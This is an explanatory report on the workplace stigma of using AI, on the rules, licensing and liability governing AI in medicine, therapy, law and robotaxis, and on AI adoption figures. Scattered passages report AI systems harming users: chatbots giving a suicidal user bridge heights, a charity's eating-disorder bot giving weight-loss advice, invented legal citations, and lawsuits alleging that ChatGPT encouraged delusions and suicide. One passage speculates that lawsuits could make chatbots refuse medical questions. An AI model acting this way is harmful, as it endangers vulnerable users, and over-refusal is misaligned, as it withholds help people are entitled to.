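*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one, 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. In another, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it frequently tended to choose candidates who used it daily. All the evaluators were judging strangers, so the effect may be weaker among colleagues who know each other's work.

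Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers assess the same Python code. Some read that its author had used AI. Dataconomy reports that these engineers rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 among the others, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Their ratings of the code's quality barely differed. The competence penalty for using AI was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men.

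Clinicians rate a doctor who uses AI as less skilled. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, rated a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using AI to check a decision and 3.79 when using it as the main tool for making one. The gap between 5.93 and 3.79 is about one and a half standard deviations. Part of it may be fair, since a doctor who leaves the main decision to a chatbot may really be less skilled. But using AI to check a decision is hardly a sign of incompetence, and the same clinicians considered AI useful for accuracy. Clinicians' opinions of each other affect their business, because patients often find specialists through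 referrals from other clinicians.

People also trust others less when they admit to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when people were told that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only proofread it.

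These are all opinions. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to act on theirs. One group earned a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in a grid, and some of them could get the answers from an AI model. A second group of 491 British people then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the first group's bonuses, with nothing to gain from doing so. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of anyone who had relied on AI for every task. Some people in such games destroy money for no apparent reason, so AI use doesn't explain the whole 36 percent, but the destruction rose steadily with the amount of AI use. Counting emojis is also close to the worst case for an AI user, because the bonus was a reward for effort.

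### Labels on paintings, stories and doctors

Labels on finished work have less consistent effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as made by AI. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare found no clear penalty for short fiction. They gave each of 254 readers one of two AI-written stories, attributed to a human author, an AI or nobody. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with no name, and these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a slight penalty.

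The label did change how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that the human had spent about 148 minutes on it and the AI 6 minutes, and readers who imagined more work enjoyed the story more. This resembles Veblen's spoon, which lost most of its value once its owner knew that a machine had made it. The fiction readers judged machine work less harshly than Veblen expected, perhaps because they weren't buying the story or showing it to anyone.

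Patients seem to care more about who does the work. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. People rated the doctor as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to make an appointment, when the advertisement mentioned AI in diagnosis and treatment than when it promised that the practice never used AI. That promise may have attracted people and so exaggerated the gap. But *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 1,276 American adults, found a penalty even for doctors who used AI only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 for administrative AI and to 3.16 for diagnostic AI.

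### Where the penalty disappears

The penalty for using AI depends partly on the task. In the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, AI users seemed less suitable for handwriting notes but slightly more suitable for sending personalised emails, a digital task that suits AI. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, similarly reports that people are judged harshly for using AI for social tasks that bind people together, but criticised much less for using it for code or schedules.

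Familiarity with AI may matter more. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, repeated the code-review experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to write code themselves. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes on the author's AI use and seniority. AI use lowered the author's rated competence by only 0.07 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the earlier one. Reviewers did mark down junior authors for identical code.

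In the earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, only 41 percent of reviewers had adopted AI. Butler and colleagues point out that the penalty came from the non-adopters, who marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters. This fits Reif and colleagues' finding about managers, but it doesn't prove that using AI makes people tolerant, because people who already disliked AI may have declined to adopt it. The Microsoft result is also uncertain, because the disclosure was a line in the note attached to the code, and nobody checked how many reviewers noticed it.

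Other evidence suggests that familiarity does not always reduce the stigma. Schilke and Reimann found that a favourable view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). In the experiment with doctors' advertisements, people under 45 reacted more strongly against AI than older people did, though this result was exploratory. The findings may differ because engineers who review each other's code do the same job with the same tools, while patients pay for the doctor's own judgement. If so, the stigma may fade inside a profession but persist among its clients.

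### Hiding it

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), which hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The best performers could win a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. The first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for the second. As a result, the second group was less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, even though the evaluator had promised to judge workers on accuracy.

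Making AI use visible reduced workers' reliance on it by about a seventh, which is a real loss but far from enough to keep AI out of the work. The effect could be larger in law or medicine, where clients pay for judgement, since the workers mostly feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. They had reason to worry, because when Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

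Unlike these freelancers, most office workers can choose not to mention that they use AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work and 61 percent had avoided revealing it. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026) reports a survey of Britain and Ireland by Clio, which sells software to law firms. In that survey, 89 percent of legal professionals used AI, but only 7 percent of clients remembered their lawyer mentioning it. Some clients may have forgotten, and some lawyers may see no more need to mention AI than a spellchecker.

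People may also conceal AI use from researchers. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students whether they and their peers used AI. About 60 percent said they did, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, students who tried to explain the gap mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. But students may overestimate how much others use AI, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

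Bans can also lead people to use AI secretly. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that five of the eight whose employers prohibited AI used it anyway. They had an unusually strong reason to, because AI made up for tools that worked poorly for them.

People who hide their use of AI can gain standing as well as avoid the penalty for disclosing it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 readers judge them without knowing which was which. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more competent, more confident and much better educated. The writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

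People who hide their AI use risk being exposed, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when somebody else reveals it. Suppose a client's trust falls by 18 percent when someone admits using AI, as investors' trust did when they learned that a firm had used it in its advertisements, and by 30 percent when someone is caught. Hiding it then loses less trust on average if the chance of being caught is below 60 percent, as it likely is for someone who used AI to polish a memo. The threshold is higher still once the favourable impression made by undisclosed AI is counted.

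Hidden use harms other people, though. Niszczota and Grützner's participants punished workers more when they had only the workers' word that they hadn't used AI than when they knew it was true, so honest people come under suspicion too. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of knowledge workers, warns that people who hide their use can't teach each other or settle on shared norms. The stigma seems to weaken as people come to see AI use as normal, and concealment may slow that change, because people who don't know their colleagues use AI will go on thinking it unusual.

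### Protecting the standing of human work

Professions are still deciding what authors must disclose and what they must do themselves. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports that reviewers of research papers treat AI-assisted manuscripts with suspicion, and that authors often can't remember which parts the AI contributed. Even an honest disclosure may therefore be inaccurate. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI models that review papers. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to their ratings, but naming an AI as the author lowered the rating from every model. These results come from AI reviewers rather than people, but many professions seem to be making the same distinction, accepting AI as a tool and objecting to it as an author.

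STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to explain their papers on video for its 2027 meeting, but does not ban AI from submissions. This lets authors who understand their work keep their standing without having to prove how they wrote it. It also makes hiding AI use pointless, because an author who can't explain a proof looks bad whether or not a model produced it. A similar test would suit doctors and lawyers better than novelists, whose readers don't need an explanation.

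A "human-made" label certifies that a person made the work. Unlike the colour laws that kept margarine white, it marks the expensive product and requires nothing from makers of the cheap one. The experiments suggest two difficulties. Putting a human name on short stories did not raise their ratings by a statistically detectable amount, and people distrust unverified claims not to have used AI. A label would probably need inspections, as organic food does, and checking how somebody wrote a book is harder than checking how a crop was grown. It could still support a premium market for art or personal letters, where people care about the effort itself.

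If these norms hold, people will use AI in high-status work and put their own names on it. The cheese enzyme from modified microbes spread similarly, inside a product that people already respected. Stigma would then affect who gets the credit and the money much more than how much of the work AI does.

### Miller's moral backlash

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a much stronger claim, that public anger could make artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, much less likely to arrive by 2043. Films and novels have already taught people to fear AI, so an outrage only has to connect that fear to something real. He expected the outrages to come from unemployment among professionals, sexual uses of AI and violence. Once people saw AI research itself as evil, researchers would change careers, investors and suppliers would withdraw, and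 governments could easily pass laws that most people already agreed with. Miller thought this could slow AI more than any formal moratorium.

Some readers replied that the internet and video games also attracted moral disapproval and nobody banned them. Others stressed the incentives, noting that AI is useful in almost every industry, computing gets cheaper every year, and a company can do AI research in private, whereas nuclear and genetic research need controlled materials or special laboratories. One reader expected a backlash but thought it would target misuse of ordinary AI products rather than the most advanced research. Miller answered that the great benefits of AI were speculative, and that activists had already crippled fields such as behaviour genetics despite their promise. He also considered the United States the only significant developer, so he thought restraint there would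 be enough. His view of the United States now looks outdated, since Röttger and colleagues included a Chinese model, DeepSeek, among the three leading systems they tested.

The experiments support some of Miller's psychological claims. People do moralise about AI, and the British participants gave up their own money to punish its users. But people usually complain that the user is lazy or incompetent, not that the developer is evil. A lawyer who hides AI use from clients still pays the AI company, so this kind of stigma does little to cut off the money that Miller expected to dry up. Investors have put far more into AI since he wrote, and the lawyers and software engineers he expected to lead the revolt have mostly adopted it.

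Miller's deadline is still seventeen years away, and the first trigger he discussed, mass unemployment among professionals, hasn't happened. People who lose their careers to AI would have a stronger grievance than people who think a colleague is cutting corners, and no reason to hide it.

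## Can licensing, regulation and liability keep AI out of high-stakes work?

Courts let only licensed people represent others, so a company can't quietly sell legal representation by a machine, though a lawyer can draft a contract with AI without telling the client. Medicine, therapy and taxi driving are regulated too. Some rules exclude AI outright. Others let AI do the work if a licensed person approves the result and takes responsibility for it. The rest only add costs, through tests, records or insurance.

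Requiring a professional's signature limits how much AI can save. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour takes five hours to write a document. If AI writes it for $5 and the lawyer takes an hour to check it, the price falls from $1,500 to $305, but without the signature it would fall to $5. Better AI can't reduce the $305 much further unless the lawyer checks faster, and the number of lawyers still limits the number of documents.

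### Medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

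The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would send a baffling case to specialists, so another *Science* study, from April 2026, is the better guide to ordinary care. It used real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between arrival and admission. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, still wanted controlled trials on current patients, according to Hoodline (2026), because good scores on past cases don't prove that care will be safe. Microsoft plans such a trial at Rodman's hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

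Regulation could keep an AI doctor off the market even if it did well in trials. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease is generally a medical device, and its developer needs the FDA's authorisation for a stated use. This requirement suits a program that looks for one disease much better than a model that can attempt any diagnosis. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely on it. In January 2026 the FDA began interpreting this exemption more generously, so software that offers a doctor a single recommendation can often qualify. The easiest legal route for AI is therefore to advise a doctor who makes the decision.

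Payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare pays a physician to interpret a scan, but it usually pays nothing when software interprets one alone. Eye examinations are an exception. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and reports a result without a doctor's interpretation. In its main trial, with 900 patients, it identified about 87 percent of those with the disease and about 90 percent of those without. Medicare has had a billing code for such examinations since 2021, and the manufacturer accepts liability for the software's errors. But Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 uses of the code by mid-2023 in a large collection of American insurance claims, although nearly 40 million Americans have diabetes. Removing the legal barriers wasn't enough, because clinics still had to buy cameras and change how they worked.

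Malpractice law mostly adds cost, and it can push doctors toward AI or away from it. A doctor who follows unusual advice from AI and harms a patient may have departed from the standard of care, but a doctor who ignores correct advice from AI leaves evidence for the patient's lawyer. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. If AI becomes normal practice, fear of lawsuits could push doctors to use it rather than avoid it.

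### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Deena Mousa reports in a 2025 essay in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year and that vacancies were also at a record high. By then the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology.

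Rules explain part of this. Federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and Mousa found that some malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed. Another reason is that radiologists do more than interpret images, which took up only 36 percent of their time in one study. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising examinations and teaching. Many of the tools were also narrow, and some performed worse on scans from hospitals outside their training data.

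A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening suggests how much work AI can save when a doctor still has to sign. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, researchers used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader. This cut readings by 44 percent without missing more cancers. If AI cut all image reading by that much, a radiologist who spends 36 percent of the day reading images would save about 16 percent of the day. If demand for radiologists' work grew by 5 percent a year, it would use up that saving in under four years.

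The signature requirement is therefore only one reason radiologists are still in demand, but it will matter more as AI improves. When the tools were narrow, hospitals would have wanted a radiologist even without the requirement. If a system could read every kind of scan better than a radiologist, the law would be the main obstacle to using it without one.

Utah has gone further than most places in removing the requirement for a doctor's signature. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes new prescriptions and drugs that people often abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company bought malpractice insurance for the AI.

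### Therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, which since August 2025 has barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it on recorded sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

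Nevada passed a similar law in 2025 that bars companies from claiming their AI can provide mental health care. Utah's milder law only adds costs. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

There is evidence for both approaches. Dartmouth researchers gave a chatbot called Therabot to adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, the depressed participants' symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, and staff monitored the conversations. But in 2025, Stanford researchers posing as a user who had just lost a job asked several chatbots which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and some answered with the bridges' heights.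 In 2023 an American eating disorders charity withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users complained that it gave them advice on losing weight.

The models behind those failures are now old, and the Illinois law doesn't allow a better one to qualify by passing a test. People can still discuss their troubles with a general chatbot, since the law doesn't appear to cover companies that don't offer therapy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. The ban may therefore push people from products that specialists designed for therapy towards general chatbots.

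### Law

Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though states define practice differently. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned of prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 for claiming to offer a "robot lawyer" when it had never tested whether its service was as good as a lawyer's.

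These rules exclude AI from representing anyone, but they don't stop a lawyer from using it. In federal court a lawyer must sign each filing and answer for its contents, but this protects the client only if the lawyer checks them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings.

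People who represent themselves can sign their own filings, so AI can help them without a lawyer, and this may be how it first spreads in law without a professional's signature. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems, so for many of them AI would not replace a lawyer.

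England has been more flexible. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts through the courts and charges as little as £2 for a letter. The AI may not propose case law, and the client has to approve each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for all the work, but a lawyer doesn't have to write every letter.

### Driving

Waymo runs the largest American service of robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. Requiring human sign-off would make little sense here, because a person who had to supervise every trip would be a driver. Regulators therefore use permits to allow or exclude the service in a given place.

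In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). By early September Waymo served 14 American cities, and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But the service doesn't cover the whole of any city it operates in, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

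*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that riders in California took a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo trips in September 2026, but that the cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Those empty miles cost money, and a robotaxi isn't clearly cheaper than the service it replaces. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with $16 on Uber. If that is still roughly true, robotaxis aren't yet cheap enough to meet the cost test for confinement.

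In November California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" after several incidents in construction zones. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) places the recent ones on Highway 101. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every other state, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that they had not resumed by November 30. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the order with the company's safety record. The regulator and the company can both be right, because a car that crashes less than people do on average may still handle one situation badly. In this case the people at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in it.

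Driverless cars face different rules depending on which level of government decides. New York City is closed to Waymo, and Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the city's resistance to the mayor, labour unions and the taxi lobby rather than to any technical problem. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots in the rest of the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars, so local taxi drivers could not get city councils to restrict them. A 2025 law added a state permit requirement.

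### Who pays when AI makes a mistake?

Today the person or company that used the AI usually pays first for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A doctor or lawyer who relies on AI is also responsible for the result. Software contracts often limit what the user can recover from the developer, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may take on most of the risk.

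Insurance would normally spread that risk, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

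Insurers worry that many customers will make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 to an AI error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than about $2 million. If all the firms use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion. It needs far more capital to cover the second case, so it charges more or refuses coverage.

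Other insurers do cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses that chatbots cause. Insurers can price the risk more easily when an AI system has a good record, as in driving. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than with human drivers. An insurer can set a premium from numbers like those, but it has nothing comparable for a new model that gives legal advice. Developers also replace their models so often that a record may be out of date by the time it is long enough to use.

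### Europe's new liability law

A new EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid liability. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove or if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

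The directive only adds cost, and it adds much more in medicine than in law. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a patient harmed by diagnostic software may have a claim, while a client who loses a contract dispute because of bad AI advice would have to sue under other laws. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI under ordinary negligence rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

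The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties are a stronger barrier than added cost but a weaker one than requiring a human signature. An amendment has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act's list includes AI that helps judges decide cases but not AI that helps lawyers argue them.

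### The American lawsuits against OpenAI

No similar statute covers the whole United States, so courts are deciding case by case. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The companies involved settled in early 2026, so the case did not resolve whether chatbot companies are liable for such harm.

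Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court has ruled on the allegations.

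These suits target the general chatbots that the therapy laws seem to miss. If the states win, OpenAI would probably pay damages and change the product, which would raise its costs. But a company that fears more lawsuits might also make its chatbot refuse medical and emotional questions, as seed companies held back new varieties after the crop settlements. Users would then lose access to AI for this work even though no law excluded it.

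### Do the rules protect the public or the professions?

The case for protection rests on failures that have already happened. Besides the invented citations and the bad advice on eating disorders, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had withheld information about the accident. Test scores would not have revealed that. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems do some hard tasks well and fail at easier ones. A patient can't tell which kind of task a question is, and someone in a mental health crisis is even less able to judge.

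The argument that these rules protect incumbents rests on who supports the rules and who goes without help because of them. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the therapy law, and taxi interests helped keep Waymo out of New York. Lawyers largely write the rules on who may practise law. This doesn't prove bad faith, since social workers also see the patients whom chatbots have harmed. But a rule based on comparing AI with a competent professional leaves out people who can't get one, and they gain the most from a cheap substitute.

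One way to judge a rule is by whether AI could ever satisfy it. A developer can, at least in principle, collect the evidence that the FDA or California's DMV requires. Generic drugs escaped confinement partly because regulators set a standard of evidence that their makers could meet. The Illinois law and the rules on legal practice set no such standard. They depend on who does the work, so the Illinois law would apply even to a model that outperformed every therapist in the state. Such rules may be reasonable while the evidence is poor, but better evidence alone can't end them, so they are the most likely to become regulatory lock-in.

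Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Temporary permission partly avoids both problems. Utah's prescription pilot and California's permits let regulators watch a system in use and stop it when it fails. California's DMV did this when it ordered Waymo off the freeways, and Waymo kept carrying passengers on other roads.

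## Is frontier AI confined to niches today?

ChatGPT reached the public only four years ago, so no use of today's AI can yet meet the ten-year test for confinement. The 2026 data show that AI is so far spreading through the economy, among businesses of every size. But most users rely on AI for only a small part of their work. The heaviest users tend to have well-paid, respected jobs.

### Counting businesses

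Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0 percent had, and that 28.2 percent expected to be using it six months later. In November 2025 the share was 17.3 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the census data. The 25.0 percent figure is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. By contrast, sales of manufactured homes have stayed low since the early 2000s.

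The census figure depends heavily on wording. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI that a business used to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. A broader question immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Since October 19, 2026 the form has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that the old name was AI. Willison (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*) traces the change to an executive order. The newest figure probably reflects the new wording, which may have confused some businesses.

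Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data cover customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who aren't a random sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey of American executives which implies that 78 percent of the workforce worked for an employer that used AI.

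Part of the difference comes from counting workers instead of firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If 40 percent of these large firms and 24 percent of smaller ones used AI, about 24 percent of all firms would use it, but 33 percent of workers would have an employer that did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar gap in data from the winter of 2025–26, with 18 percent of firms using AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

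That step accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 percent, so the rest must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that people filling in the census form may count only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI. About a tenth of the census respondents didn't know whether their business used AI.

### Many users, few hours

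A business counts as a user if one employee uses AI once in two weeks, so surveys of workers are a better guide to how much work AI does. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study involving Gallup found that 28 percent used it at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

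The benefits are more concentrated than the use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those who worked, 45 percent used AI for their job at least monthly, but only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours a week or more. That 9 percent accounted for over half of all the hours saved. More than two thirds of the senior executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. All these figures are self-reported, and some people hide their AI use.

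Most firms have not noticed an effect on their results. Nine in ten of the same executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. A company could report such an effect after saving a little by cancelling a translation contract, without becoming noticeably more productive. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Such reorganisation takes time, as it did when factories switched to electricity.

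User counts and revenue also give different impressions. More than a billion people use AI, but many pay nothing and ask only occasional questions. Revenue shows how much customers will pay, and a few heavy customers can account for a lot of it, because companies that build AI into their software pay by the amount of text the model processes. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. That reflects very fast growth for two young companies, but it is still less than a thousandth of world output.

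### Where the use is concentrated

More than 60 percent of American computing and publishing businesses use AI. Rates are also high in professional services, education and finance, but lower in agriculture, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national census data. Low use in construction is weak evidence of confinement, because language models can't do physical work such as bricklaying.

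Health care has strict rules, but 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. A clinic counts as a user if its receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot, so AI could be common across health care and still be almost absent from unsupervised diagnosis. You therefore can't tell from figures for whole sectors whether rules are keeping AI out of a particular task.

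Data on tasks are better for judging whether AI is confined to niches. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies what people ask Claude to do by the occupation that normally does it. In the June 2026 edition, computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30 percent of use but only 4 percent of American jobs (Anthropic, 2026). Claude is popular with programmers, so the index probably exaggerates how much of all AI use is coding. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) describes a survey of 2,474 small-business owners in which 64 percent used AI to write marketing material and only 15 percent used it for software.

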